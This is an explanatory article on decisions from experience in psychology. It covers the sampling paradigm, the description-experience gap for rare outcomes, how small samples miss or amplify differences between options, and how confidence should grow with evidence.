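# Decisions from Experience: Sampling, Search Length and Confidence

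## The sampling task and the first results

In a decision from experience, a person learns about the options by observing draws from them, that is, by trying them and seeing what happens. People make many everyday choices this way, such as whether to back up a hard drive or go on a first date, without being told the probabilities. In a decision from description, the person is told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as on the leaflet in a box of medicine. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared the two in the laboratory and found that people facing the same options often choose differently depending on how they learned about them.

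*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes a parent and a doctor who disagree about a childhood vaccine. The parent has read on a government website that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever afterwards and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen either reaction. If the way people learn about a rare event affects how much it matters to them, the two could disagree even though both have the facts right.

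In *Experience and description*, Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) treat learning from description and learning from experience as a continuum. They define description as a full or partial summary in symbols, and experience as an understanding that someone reaches by interacting with the environment. They also point out that a description has an author, who decides what to include.

### Lotteries and expected value

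Most of this research uses lotteries. A lottery here is any option that yields one of several amounts of money, each with a fixed probability. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, compare lotteries to the fruit fly in biology: odd creatures with no real-life content, but convenient, and similar in structure to a great many real choices. One pair turns up again and again:

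- A: 4 with probability .8, otherwise 0
- B: 3 for sure

The expected value of an option is its average payoff in the long run, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results (EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ). Option A has an expected value of .8 × 4 + .2 × 0 = 3.2, and option B has an expected value of 3. Someone who took A a thousand times would end up with about 3,200, compared with exactly 3,000 from B. The idea goes back to letters about gambling between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat in the mid-1600s, when choosing rationally meant taking the option with the higher expected value.

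Most people who read the two options take B anyway. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered this pair in 1979, only 20% chose A. That isn't necessarily a mistake if, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the 18th century, each extra unit of money adds less value, or utility, than the one before. For instance, if utility is the square root of the amount, B is worth about 1.73 and A only .8 × 2 = 1.6.

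But Bernoulli's idea can't explain what happens when both probabilities are divided by four, making the choice one between 4 with probability .2 and 3 with probability .25. Dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger, so anyone who preferred the sure 3 in the original pair should still prefer the 3. In the 2004 experiment, 36% of the people who read the original pair chose the 4, compared with 64% of those who read the pair with the smaller probabilities.

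Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory deals with cases like this through decision weights. In this theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight, which is higher than the outcome's probability when that probability is small and lower when it is large. Researchers infer the weights from choices, so the theory doesn't imply that people would misstate a probability if asked for it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) restate the theory's other main part, a value function that flattens for larger gains and losses and is steeper for losses than for gains.

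Some made-up weights show the effect. If the amounts of money stay as they are but a probability of .8 counts as .6, A is worth .6 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than 3. If a probability of .1 counts as .2, a gamble that pays 32 with probability .1 is worth 6.4, twice its expected value of 3.2, and looks much better than a sure 3. The same overweighting would explain why one person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

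### Probabilities that people know and probabilities that people count

Someone who reads "probability .8" and someone who has seen eight 4s in ten draws have different kinds of knowledge. The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). People can calculate an a priori probability from the set-up. Knight writes that it would be silly to throw a perfect die a few hundred thousand times to find out how often it lands on a given face. People can find a statistical probability, such as the chance that a building will burn down, only by counting cases. Knight adds a third category, estimates, for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to expand a factory.

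Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, apply this distinction to the laboratory, where decisions from description involve a priori probabilities and decisions from experience involve statistical ones. So a person who learns by drawing never knows the probabilities exactly, no matter how many draws they make. They can't even be certain of having seen every possible outcome, as Wulff and colleagues note. Knight's fire insurer has to group buildings that are not really alike, but every click on a given button draws from the same distribution, so the number of draws is the main limit on what a participant can find out.

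Knight also remarked that people's actions depend as much on their confidence in an opinion as on how favourable it is. This matters here because people in the standard version of the task are told to stop sampling when they feel confident enough.

### One trial

In the sampling paradigm, a participant sees two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each button stands for a lottery, but the participant doesn't know which amounts are possible, how likely they are, or whether one of the buttons always pays the same amount.

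Suppose the left button is A and the right button is B. The participant clicks left and sees a 4, clicks left again and sees another 4, then clicks right and sees a 3. They might go back and forth, or stay on one side for a while before switching. Hertwig and colleagues let people draw in any order and as often as they liked, and encouraged them to continue until they felt confident enough to decide which button to draw from for real. Participants earn and lose nothing from these draws, and each one takes only a little time and effort.

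When participants decide to stop sampling, they pick a button and receive the outcome of a single draw from that lottery in real money. In the 2004 experiment, participants went through all their problems first and played out the chosen options at the end.

### Tasks in which every draw pays

Researchers also use two other tasks that look almost the same on the screen. The partial-feedback paradigm has no separate sampling phase. Every click pays, and participants see what they got. This creates a tension between exploration (clicking to find out more) and exploitation (clicking whatever has looked best so far), because learning about the other button means giving up a turn on the current favourite. The full-feedback paradigm also pays on every click, but it shows participants what the other button would have paid, so they can learn about both without giving up a turn.

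The first surprising results came from the partial-feedback task. Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between buttons they initially knew nothing about, and reported the results in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*. The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy lists the results for each problem in his commentary, *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (2003). The figures are averages over 48 participants and 400 trials. Participants chose A over B 63% of the time, compared with 20% for Kahneman and Tversky's readers. They chose a .1 chance of winning 32 over a sure 3 only 28% of the time. With losses, they chose the gamble 60% of the time, preferring a .1 chance of losing 32 to a certain loss of 3.

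It's hard to tell from this what made the difference. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents read the odds and chose once, while Barron and Erev's learned the odds from outcomes and chose hundreds of times. Earlier work had shown that either change can affect people's judgments and decisions. The sampling paradigm separates the two, because participants learn from outcomes but make only one choice that counts. The unusual choices should disappear in this task if they came from repetition, and remain if they came from learning by experience.

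### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues ran this test with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the lotteries and half sampled from buttons. Each student saw three of six problems taken from Barron and Erev's experiment, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. Everyone got $4.50 for showing up plus 2 cents per point.

Each problem has one option that contains a rare outcome. Hertwig and colleagues defined a rare outcome, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their words, as one with a probability of .2 or less. The table shows how many people chose that option. Where a lottery's listed probabilities add up to less than 1, it pays 0 the rest of the time.

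| Option with the rare outcome | Other option | Rare outcome | Chose it from description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at .8 | 3 for sure | 0 at .2 (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| −32 at .1 | −3 for sure | −32 at .1 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 32 at .1 | 3 for sure | 32 at .1 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| −4 at .8 | −3 for sure | 0 at .2 (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 4 at .2 | 3 at .25 | 4 at .2 (good) | 64% | 44% |
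| 32 at .025 | 3 at .25 | 32 at .025 (good) | 64% | 12% |

The average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points. With so few people per cell, the 20-point difference for the choice between a .2 chance of 4 and a .25 chance of 3 was not statistically significant, but the other five differences were. The experience group's choices were also close to those Barron and Erev had found with paid repeated choices (a correlation of .93 across problems). The unusual choices therefore occur even without repeated choice, which makes learning from outcomes the more likely explanation.

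The gambles in the first and third rows, 4 at .8 and 32 at .1, both have an expected value of 3.2, and the alternative to each is a sure 3. Sampling made people much keener on 4 at .8 and much less keen on 32 at .1. Experience therefore can't simply make people bolder or better at finding the higher expected value, because either effect should have raised both numbers. The gambles differ in their rare outcome, which is the disappointing 0 for 4 at .8 and the prize for 32 at .1. A person who gives the rare outcome little thought will like the first gamble more, but will see the second as a button that mostly pays nothing.

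In all six problems, people who sampled chose the option more often than people who read descriptions when its rare outcome was bad, and less often when it was good. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people choosing from experience behave as if they underweight rare outcomes, whereas in prospect theory people overweight them when gambles are described.

People who read descriptions tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and with losses they do the reverse. The four problems with a sure option also reveal a reversal of this fourfold pattern in people who sampled, and Wulff and colleagues use the 2004 data to show both. The description group doesn't fit the pattern perfectly, since only 48% chose the gamble for 32, and prospect theory's overweighting of small probabilities would suggest a higher share. The evidence for a reversal on that problem comes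 from the drop to 20% in the sampling group.

The two options in a problem differed by at most 0.2 points in expected value, or 0.4 cents at 2 cents a point. Because neither option was obviously better, the design is good for detecting how people weigh outcomes. It is less useful for estimating how often experience would lead someone into an expensive mistake.

### Card decks in Ohio

Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) introduced the sampling task in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*. They wanted to compare people with foraging animals. A bee can't read a probability, so it has to learn about flowers by visiting them. Weber and colleagues collected 226 human choice problems from earlier studies, each offering a gamble or a sure thing of equal expected value, and found that all of them had described the options to participants.

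In the experiment, 110 students at Ohio State University learned about their options by sampling, as a bee does. Each student had two decks of 50 cards with amounts of money on them. One deck always paid the same amount, and the other was a gamble with the same expected value. Students could turn over cards, replacing each one, until they had a good idea which deck was better. They drew about 20 cards per pair of decks on average. Another 55 students saw the same options as pie charts.

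The two gambles with a rare outcome gave the same result as in Haifa. Choosing between a sure $1 and a .1 chance of $10, 32% of the samplers and 60% of the readers took the gamble. Choosing between a sure $9 and a .9 chance of $10, 76% of the samplers and 28% of the readers took it.

Underweighting of rare outcomes can't explain the results for one of the other pairs, a sure $1 or an even chance of $2 or nothing, because neither outcome of the gamble was rare. The gamble was chosen by 42% of the samplers and 76% of the readers, a 34-point difference that is larger than the one for the .1 chance of $10. Something else about reading or sampling must affect choices too, at least in that problem.

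Weber's group and Hertwig's both called for separate theories of risky choice for described and experienced options. Whether the results justify this depends on how literally we take "underweight". The readers in Haifa knew the exact probabilities, while the samplers had a median of 15 draws per problem, split about evenly between the two buttons. Hertwig and colleagues judged the influence of a rare outcome against the true probabilities, which the samplers never saw. The samplers' choices could reflect how they weighed their draws, or just which draws they happened to get.

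## What a small sample shows

A student who draws seven 0s from a button can't be giving too little weight to the 32 behind it, because they don't know it's there. Before asking how people weigh the outcomes they have seen, we need to know which outcomes a small sample is likely to contain, and we can work that out from probability theory alone.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, name three things that could make people appear to underweight rare outcomes. The frequencies people observe may differ from the true probabilities, people may misjudge how often they saw something, and they may give a probability more or less weight than it deserves when they choose. The first is sampling error, which they describe as "a statistical rather than psychological phenomenon". It would affect a person with a perfect memory and no biases just as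 much.

### Outcomes that never turn up

If an outcome has probability p, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Students in the 2004 experiment drew about seven times from each button. If a gamble pays 32 with probability .1 and 0 otherwise, about 48% of people who draw from it seven times will see only 0s, since .9⁷ = .478.

The table repeats the calculation for that experiment's other rare outcomes. The last column shows what happened in Haifa, using counts from a later chapter by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*.

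| Probability of the outcome | Chance of missing it in seven draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Students who never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 21% | 14 | 20 of 75 (27%) |
| .1 | 48% | 29 | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| .025 | 84% | 119 | 19 of 25 (76%) |

The formula does well, considering that seven was only the median and some students drew much less or much more. Across all six problems, 44% of the samples lacked the rare outcome. (For the 32 at .1, the chapter counts 17 of 25 students who never saw it and the 2004 article counts 18.)

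Each gamble in these problems has only two outcomes, so a person who misses one of them sees the same amount every time, and the gamble looks like a sure thing. Fox and Hadar work this out for the choice between 32 with probability .025 and 3 with probability .25. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only 0s from the first button, and about 10 will see only 0s from the second. About 73 will therefore think they are choosing between a button that pays nothing and a button that sometimes pays 3. The second button is then the obvious choice, even though the first has the higher expected value.

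Small samples also make gambles look less variable than they are. Among people who draw seven times from the 32 gamble, the 48% who see only 0s observe no variation. On average, the variance within a sample of seven is 6/7 of the true variance, unless people correct for sample size. Hertwig and colleagues regard underestimating an option's variance as equivalent to underweighting its rare outcome.

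### Too seldom or too often

People who do see the rare outcome may still see it in the wrong proportion. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, consider someone who draws ten times from an option with an outcome that has a probability of .1. The expected number of appearances is 10 × .1 = 1. The probability of never seeing the outcome is .9¹⁰ = .35, the probability of seeing it exactly once is 10 × .1 × .9⁹ = .39, and the probability of seeing it twice or more is .26. So this person is more likely to see the outcome too seldom than too often.

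The number of appearances in a fixed number of independent draws follows a binomial distribution, and the lopsidedness comes from its skew. Wulff and colleagues give the formula for N draws:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(N·p·(1 − p))

The number of times an outcome appears in a sample has a skewness of 0 if the outcome's probability is .5. For rarer outcomes the skewness is positive, meaning that most of the distribution lies at low counts, with a long tail towards high ones. With ten draws, the skewness is 0.47 for an outcome with a probability of .2, 0.84 for .1 and 1.92 for .025. Skewness is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

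The skew arises because a count can't go below zero. With ten draws and an expected count of 1, the count can be at most 1 too low but up to 9 too high. With a hundred draws, the expected count is 10 and typical counts lie within about 3 of that, so counts near zero are rare, and counts that are too low become about as common as counts that are too high. Hertwig and Pleskac measure the asymmetry as the probability of seeing an outcome with probability .1 too rarely minus the probability of seeing it too often. The difference is 9 percentage points with 10 draws, 7 with 20, 6 with 30 and 5 with 40.

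On average, samples show rare outcomes at their true frequency, even though more people see too few of them than too many. In the 2004 article's example, 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option that produces a rare outcome with probability .1. An expected 392 of them will see the outcome less than twice, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice. The later chapter adds that the average frequency over all 1,000 people is still .1, because a sample proportion is an unbiased estimate. Fewer people see the outcome too often, but their samples are further from the true probability. With ten draws, those who see it too rarely observe a frequency of 0, and those who see it too often observe an average frequency of .23.

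In the ten-draw case, only 35% of people see the rare outcome less often than expected, although Wulff and colleagues write that most people with finite samples will. With seven draws, most people see it more often than expected. The expected count is 0.7, so seeing the outcome even once is enough, and 52% of people do. Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010) point out in *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* that a sample of seven can never show a probability of exactly .1. People who draw seven times see the outcome either 0% or at least 14% of the time. For samples this small, the large share of people who never see the outcome is a better guide to what goes wrong than the balance between "too seldom" and "too often".

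The Haifa data are more lopsided than we would expect from the binomial distribution. Hertwig and colleagues report that 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected, and they attribute this to the distribution's skew. But in the two problems where the rare outcome was a 0 with probability .2, 49 of 50 students saw it less often than expected, while someone who draws seven times has only a 58% chance of doing so. The students decided for themselves when to stop, which can change what a sample contains if people tend to stop after certain outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues don't discuss whether that happened here.

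### What people's samples contained

Wulff and colleagues analysed 55 data sets with free sampling, in which participants decide when to stop. These contain 40,246 trials, where a trial is one person working on one problem. The median was 20 draws per trial, counting both options together. It was 14 in risky-safe problems, which offer a gamble and a sure payoff, and 22 in risky-risky problems, which offer two gambles. Earlier studies had mostly reported medians between 9 and 19.

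The median in risky-safe problems was 14 draws, or about seven from the gamble if people divide their draws evenly, as they did in Haifa. The seven-draw calculations therefore describe a fairly typical participant, at least for problems with a sure option.

In 36% of the trials, the participant missed at least one of the possible outcomes. Observed frequencies matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases. When Wulff and colleagues plotted observed frequencies against true probabilities, the median observed frequency was too low for small probabilities, about right for medium ones and too high for large ones. In a gamble with two outcomes, the errors at the two ends occur together, because seeing the rare outcome too seldom means seeing the common one too often.

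Three studies in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (Hau, Pleskac and colleagues, 2008) show how much more accurate samples become when people draw more. All three used the six Haifa problems with students in Basel. The second paid ten times as much per point as the first, and people sampled more. The third required 100 draws per problem, which people could divide between the two options as they liked. The last column shows how far the observed frequency of the non-zero outcome typically was from its true probability.

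| Study | Median draws per problem | Samples without the rare outcome | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 11 | 50.3% | 10.9 points |
| Stakes ten times higher | 33 | 25% | 5.0 points |
| 100 draws required | 100 | 10% | 3.3 points |

A tenth of the samples still lacked the rare outcome after 100 draws, partly because one of the problems includes an outcome of 32 with probability .025. A person who takes 50 draws from that button has a 28% chance of missing it.

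People who choose to sample more may differ from people who don't, so it's useful to have data where everyone drew the same number of times. In one of the 2010 experiments, Hau and colleagues stated the value of a sure payoff and had 40 students sample only the gamble, pausing five times to choose. The average difference between observed and true probabilities was 12.3 percentage points after 5 draws, 8.2 after 10, 5.5 after 20, 4.8 after 35 and 4.1 after 50. In theory, this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so the first few draws remove most of it and each later one removes less. Ten times as many draws should cut the error to a little under a third, and here it fell to a third, from 12.3 to 4.1.

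### Why the options look further apart than they are

An error in the observed frequencies carries over to the observed averages. Hertwig and Pleskac illustrate this with a choice between a .1 chance of 32 and a sure 3. A person who draws seven times from each button may well see seven 0s and seven 3s, so the averages differ by 3. The expected values are 3.2 and 3, a difference of only 0.2. The options therefore look 15 times as far apart as they are, and the sure 3 looks better although its expected value is lower.

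If the 32 turns up once in seven draws, the gamble's average is 4.57, which is 1.57 more than the sure 3. If it turns up twice, the average is 9.14, which is 6.14 more. So no sample of seven draws can show a difference as small as the true one.

Hertwig and Pleskac use the term "amplification effect" for this tendency of small samples to enlarge the difference between options. They introduced it in a 2008 book chapter, with a short proof, suggested by Maarten Speekenbrink, that the effect holds for any two options. Let A be the option with the higher expected value and B the other option, and let D be the average of the draws from A minus the average of the draws from B. E stands for the long-run average over many samples, P for probability, and a vertical bar inside brackets for "given that".

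1. A sample average is neither too high nor too low in the long run. Therefore E(D) = EV(A) − EV(B), the true difference.
2. Some samples favour A or show a tie (D ≥ 0), and others favour B (D < 0). Splitting the long-run average into these two parts gives E(D) = P(D ≥ 0) · E(D | D ≥ 0) + P(D < 0) · E(D | D < 0).
3. The distance between the two averages is |D|, which ignores the direction. Dropping the minus sign from all the samples that favour B gives E(|D|) = P(D ≥ 0) · E(D | D ≥ 0) − P(D < 0) · E(D | D < 0).
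4. E(D | D < 0) is negative by definition, and subtracting a negative number makes the total larger. So E(|D|) is at least as large as E(D), which is the true difference.

In the seven-draw example, the sample favours the sure 3 with probability .478, always by 3 points, which contributes −1.435 to the true difference. It favours the gamble with probability .522, by 3.13 points on average, which contributes 1.635. The two contributions add up to the true difference of 0.2. Subtracting the negative contribution instead of adding it gives 3.07, the average distance between the options in a seven-draw sample, which is about 15 times the true difference.

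The formulas in steps 2 and 3 show that E(|D|) exceeds E(D) by exactly twice the size of the negative term, so there would be no amplification on average if samples never favoured the worse option. A researcher who knows which option is better can keep track of the sign, so errors in the two directions cancel out, but a participant who doesn't know can only see how far apart the averages are.

### How large the effect is

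The proof is about averages, so a single sample can still show a smaller difference than the true one. For example, someone who draws seven times from the gamble that pays 4 with probability .8 and sees two 0s gets an average of 2.86, only 0.14 below the sure 3. Hertwig and Pleskac found that the difference was amplified in 81% of the choices in the 2004 data, by an average factor of 10.8. In a later study by Rakow, Demes and Newell, the median difference between sample averages was 2, compared with a median true difference of 0.125.

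Participants in both studies chose when to stop. If some of them stopped as soon as one option looked clearly better, their samples would show larger differences than chance alone produces. The 2010 experiment doesn't have this problem because Hau and colleagues set the number of draws. The true difference between the gamble and the sure payoff was always 0.20 Swiss francs. The median observed difference was 1.30 francs after 5 draws and 0.44 after 50, which is still more than twice the true difference.

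Wulff and colleagues looked for the amplification effect in their much larger collection by dividing the difference between the two options' values by the larger value. The median was about 40% for the averages that samplers observed and 19% for the expected values that readers of descriptions faced. This fits the effect, although some of the difference may arise because the two groups of studies didn't use exactly the same problems.

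Laboratory problems are unusual because researchers tend to pick options with nearly the same expected value, so Hertwig and Pleskac generated 1,000 random pairs of gambles. Each gamble paid an amount between 0 and 100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. They left out pairs in which one gamble was plainly superior, such as one with a bigger prize and a better chance of winning it. The average true difference in expected value across the pairs was 15.2. With two draws from each gamble, the average observed difference was 23.1, or 1.5 times the true one. With ten draws it was 17.2, or 1.1 times. After 25 draws there was almost no amplification. The median difference was amplified less than the mean, which suggests that a minority of samples with very large differences accounts for part of the effect.

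These ratios are far smaller than the factor of 10.8 in the 2004 data, mainly because their denominator, the difference in expected value, is larger. A sampling error of a few points hardly matters when one gamble is worth 15 points more than the other, but it is much larger than a difference of 0.2. When two options have the same expected value, like the decks in Weber and colleagues' experiment, any difference people observe is due to chance and the ratio is meaningless. So the experiments show how strong amplification can get when options are nearly equal in value, and the random gambles are probably a better guide to options that differ noticeably.

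### What shrinks it

According to the proof, the effect gets smaller with more draws, a larger true difference or less variance in the options. A few calculations with the Haifa gambles show how much each matters.

Larger samples bring the average observed difference between two options closer to the true difference, but slowly. For the choice between 32 with probability .1 and a sure 3, the average observed difference is 3.07 with seven draws, 2.29 with ten, 1.69 with twenty and 1.09 with fifty. Even with fifty draws, it is more than five times the true difference of 0.2.

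Increasing the true difference reduces the exaggeration much faster. Suppose the sure payoff is 1 instead of 3. The true difference is then 2.2, and the average observed difference with seven draws is 3.16. That is about 1.4 times the true difference, compared with 15 times before, with the same gamble and the same number of draws.

Lower variance also helps. The gamble that pays 4 with probability .8 has the same expected value as the gamble for 32, but its standard deviation is 1.6 instead of 9.6. With seven draws, its average observed difference from a sure 3 is 0.53, or 2.7 times the true difference.

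Hertwig and Pleskac explain all three factors as ways of lowering the probability that a sample favours the worse option, but the size of the misleading differences matters too. In the gamble for 32, 35% of samples favour the sure 3 after ten draws, and 43% do after fifty. Yet the amplification is smaller after fifty draws, because the misleading samples then favour the sure 3 by about 1 point on average instead of 3.

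### Two cars

Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that the effect extends beyond gambles. They cite a 1986 experiment in which Fong, Krantz and Nisbett asked people whether a Volvo or a Saab was less likely to need troublesome repairs. Participants read that *Consumer Reports*, drawing on experts and many readers, had found both cars mechanically sound and the Volvo slightly better on some points. They also read that two friends had had only minor trouble with their Saabs, while a third had given up on a Volvo after three years of expensive repairs. Most participants relied more on the friends than on the magazine.

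Three owners are a tiny sample, and the difference between their cars is much larger than the slight one in the magazine and favors the other car. The researchers made up the friends, so this wasn't a real sample, and an angry story about a car may be memorable for reasons unrelated to averages. Hertwig and Pleskac offer amplification as only one possible explanation for why people are content with so few draws. They think a large difference between options makes the choice feel easier.

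## Why more evidence should raise confidence

In the sampling paradigm, participants draw until they feel confident enough to choose. To judge whether they stop at a sensible point, it helps to know how confident their draws should make them. We can use probability theory to calculate this for an ideal learner, who remembers every draw and reasons about it correctly. We can then compare real people's confidence, which may be quite different, with this ideal.

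The reason more evidence should raise confidence depends on what the confidence is about. Estimate confidence is how sure a person is of an estimated value, such as a button's average payoff. Choice confidence is how sure a person is of having picked the better option. Someone who draws a hundred times from each of two very similar buttons will know both averages well but may still have little idea which is higher. After only three draws from each, a person may know neither average well but can still choose easily if one button pays about 5 and the other about 500.

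Neither kind of confidence is confidence that a gamble will win. A person who knows that a gamble pays 4 with probability .8, and otherwise nothing, can be sure that it pays more on average than a guaranteed 3, but will still get nothing one time in five. Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024), in *What's in a sample?*, call this uncertainty aleatory. More sampling cannot reduce it because it is a property of the gamble. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what a person knows and can process, and more draws can reduce it.

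### How sure to be of an average

Suppose a person wants to know a button's average payoff, θ, and has no idea beforehand what it is. The payoffs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the person knows its standard deviation, σ. They draw n payoffs, y₁ to yₙ, with an average of ȳ. Olschewski and Scheibehenne use this case as their benchmark, and the result follows in four steps.

1. A payoff yᵢ has a likelihood proportional to exp(−(yᵢ − θ)² / 2σ²), so values of θ close to yᵢ make it more likely.
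2. The draws are independent, so the learner multiplies their likelihoods, which gives exp(−Σ(yᵢ − θ)² / 2σ²).
3. The sum splits into two parts: Σ(yᵢ − θ)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(θ − ȳ)². Only n(θ − ȳ)² depends on θ, so the rest makes no difference to what the learner should believe about θ.
4. What remains is exp(−n(θ − ȳ)² / 2σ²), which is a normal distribution with mean ȳ and standard deviation σ/√n.

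The posterior distribution represents the learner's belief after seeing the data. Its standard deviation measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value, so a smaller standard deviation justifies more confidence in the estimate.

Halving the standard deviation of the estimate takes four times as many draws, because σ/√(4n) = ½ · σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw and n is the number of draws. If σ is 10, the standard deviation of the estimate is 5 after 4 draws, 2.5 after 16 and 1.25 after 64. Going from 5 to 2.5 takes 12 more draws, and going from 2.5 to 1.25 takes another 48.

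A more variable gamble also needs more draws. The gamble that pays 32 with probability .1 has six times the standard deviation of the gamble that pays 4 with probability .8. By this formula, it takes 6² = 36 times as many draws to estimate its average equally precisely, so it would take 252 draws to match the precision of seven from the steadier gamble.

Lotteries with two outcomes don't follow a bell curve, so Ostwald, Starke and Hertwig (2015), in *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience*, describe the learner's starting beliefs with a beta distribution. Its two parameters act like counts of imaginary draws of each outcome, made before the real sampling starts. With one imaginary draw of each, the learner's expected squared error after n real draws is 2/(n + 2) of its starting value. It falls to 2/9 of that value after seven draws and keeps falling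 towards zero.

### A gamble against a sure 3

In a simple example of choice confidence, a learner chooses between an option known to pay 3 for sure and a gamble that pays 4 with an unknown probability p and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher expected value only if 4p is more than 3, which means p must be above .75.

The learner begins with a uniform prior, treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A quarter of that range lies above .75, so the probability that the gamble is better starts at .25.

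Now the learner draws seven 4s in a row. A gamble that yields 4 with probability p produces this run with probability p⁷, so the learner's belief in each value of p becomes proportional to p⁷. Scaling this to total 1 gives the density 8p⁷. The learner's probability that p is above .75 is then 1 − .75⁸ = .90.

If a factory makes buttons with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone draws seven times from each, one button in eight will give seven 4s. Of those buttons, 90% are better than a sure 3.

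If the eighth draw is a 0, the belief becomes proportional to p⁷(1 − p), and the probability that the gamble is better drops to .70. The same method works for any mixture of 4s and 0s.

| Draws from the gamble | Estimated average payoff | Standard deviation of the estimate | Probability that the gamble is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.15 | .25 |
| Seven 4s | 3.56 | 0.40 | .90 |
| Seven 4s, then a 0 | 3.20 | 0.48 | .70 |
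| Eight 4s in ten draws | 3.00 | 0.48 | .54 |
| Eighty 4s in a hundred draws | 3.18 | 0.16 | .86 |

The estimates are closer to 2 than the observed averages are, because the uniform prior has the same effect as observing one extra 4 and one extra 0. After eight 4s in ten draws, the learner therefore estimates p as 9/12 = .75, which makes the gamble worth exactly 3. The gamble is still slightly more likely than not to be the better option, because p can be much further below .75 than above it.

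A short lucky run can justify more confidence in a choice than a long mixed record, because that confidence depends on how many standard deviations the estimated average payoff is from 3. After seven 4s in seven draws, the estimate is 1.4 standard deviations above 3. After eighty 4s in a hundred draws, it is 1.1 above, even though the longer record gives a much more precise estimate (a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.40).

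Runs like this are common. A gamble that pays 4 with probability .8 gives seven 4s in a row 21% of the time. The ideal learner allows for some of the amplification effect by estimating 3.56 when the observed average is 4.

### What to expect from the next draw

After seven 4s, the learner believes the next draw has an 8/9 probability of being a 4. Another 4 would raise the probability that the gamble is better from .900 to .925, and a 0 would lower it to .700. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each draw is, is 8/9 × .925 + 1/9 × .700 = .900, the same as before the draw.

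A new observation may raise or lower a belief, but on average it leaves the belief unchanged. Hart and Rinott (2022) point out in *Posterior Probabilities* that this holds for any belief and any new observation. A learner who expects the next draw, on average, to make them more confident in the gamble should already be more confident in it.

More evidence should raise confidence on average because the learner can change their mind about which option is better. After eight 4s in ten draws, the gamble has a .545 probability of being better than the sure 3. The next draw is a 4 with probability .75, which raises this to .609. It is a 0 with probability .25, which lowers it to .351, and the learner then prefers the sure 3 with a confidence of .649. The learner's average confidence in whichever option looks better therefore rises from .545 to .75 × .609 + .25 × .649 = .619.

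The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If the learner kept the same favourite whatever they drew, their confidence in it would stay the same on average. They switch only when the other option has become more likely to be the better one, so confidence rises on average whenever a draw could make them switch. A single unlucky draw can still lower it, as the first 0 does after seven 4s.

This average covers every gamble the learner considers possible. With a uniform prior, confidence in the favourite starts at .75 (in the sure 3) and rises to an average of .88 after seven draws. But an experimenter picks one gamble. If p is really .8, the learner starts out favouring the worse option, and most draws are 4s, which count against that belief. Average confidence then falls from .75 to .64 after one draw and is still only .74 after seven. So an experiment with this gamble alone could find no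 rise in confidence over the first seven draws, even if every participant reasoned perfectly.

### Strength and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from the weight of an argument, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is. Relevant new evidence can move the probability either way, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". The 0 on the eighth draw lowers the probability that the gamble is better but adds weight to the argument.

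Keynes illustrates the difference with two urns of black and white balls, one with equal numbers of each colour and the other with an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument for this has more weight when the contents are known. Similarly, the probability that the next draw from our gamble is a 4 is one half both before any sampling and after fifty 4s in a hundred draws.

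More weight doesn't always mean a more precise estimate. Keynes imagines a quantity that could be anything from 5 to 9, then new evidence that it must be 5, 8 or 9. We know more, but our best guess may now be further off. In the table above, the standard deviation of the estimate rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.48, when the first 0 appears. The fall in expected error that Ostwald and colleagues describe is an average over samples, so exceptions like this one are possible.

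Keynes also suggests, as a metaphor, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability measures the difference. This is literally true in one simple case. Suppose the learner knows that p is either .8 or .2 and thinks these equally likely. Each 4 then multiplies the odds that p is .8 by four, and each 0 divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the number of 4s minus the number of 0s. Seven 4s and one 0 justify the same confidence as eight 4s and two 0s, because the difference is 6 in both samples and the odds are 4,096 to 1.

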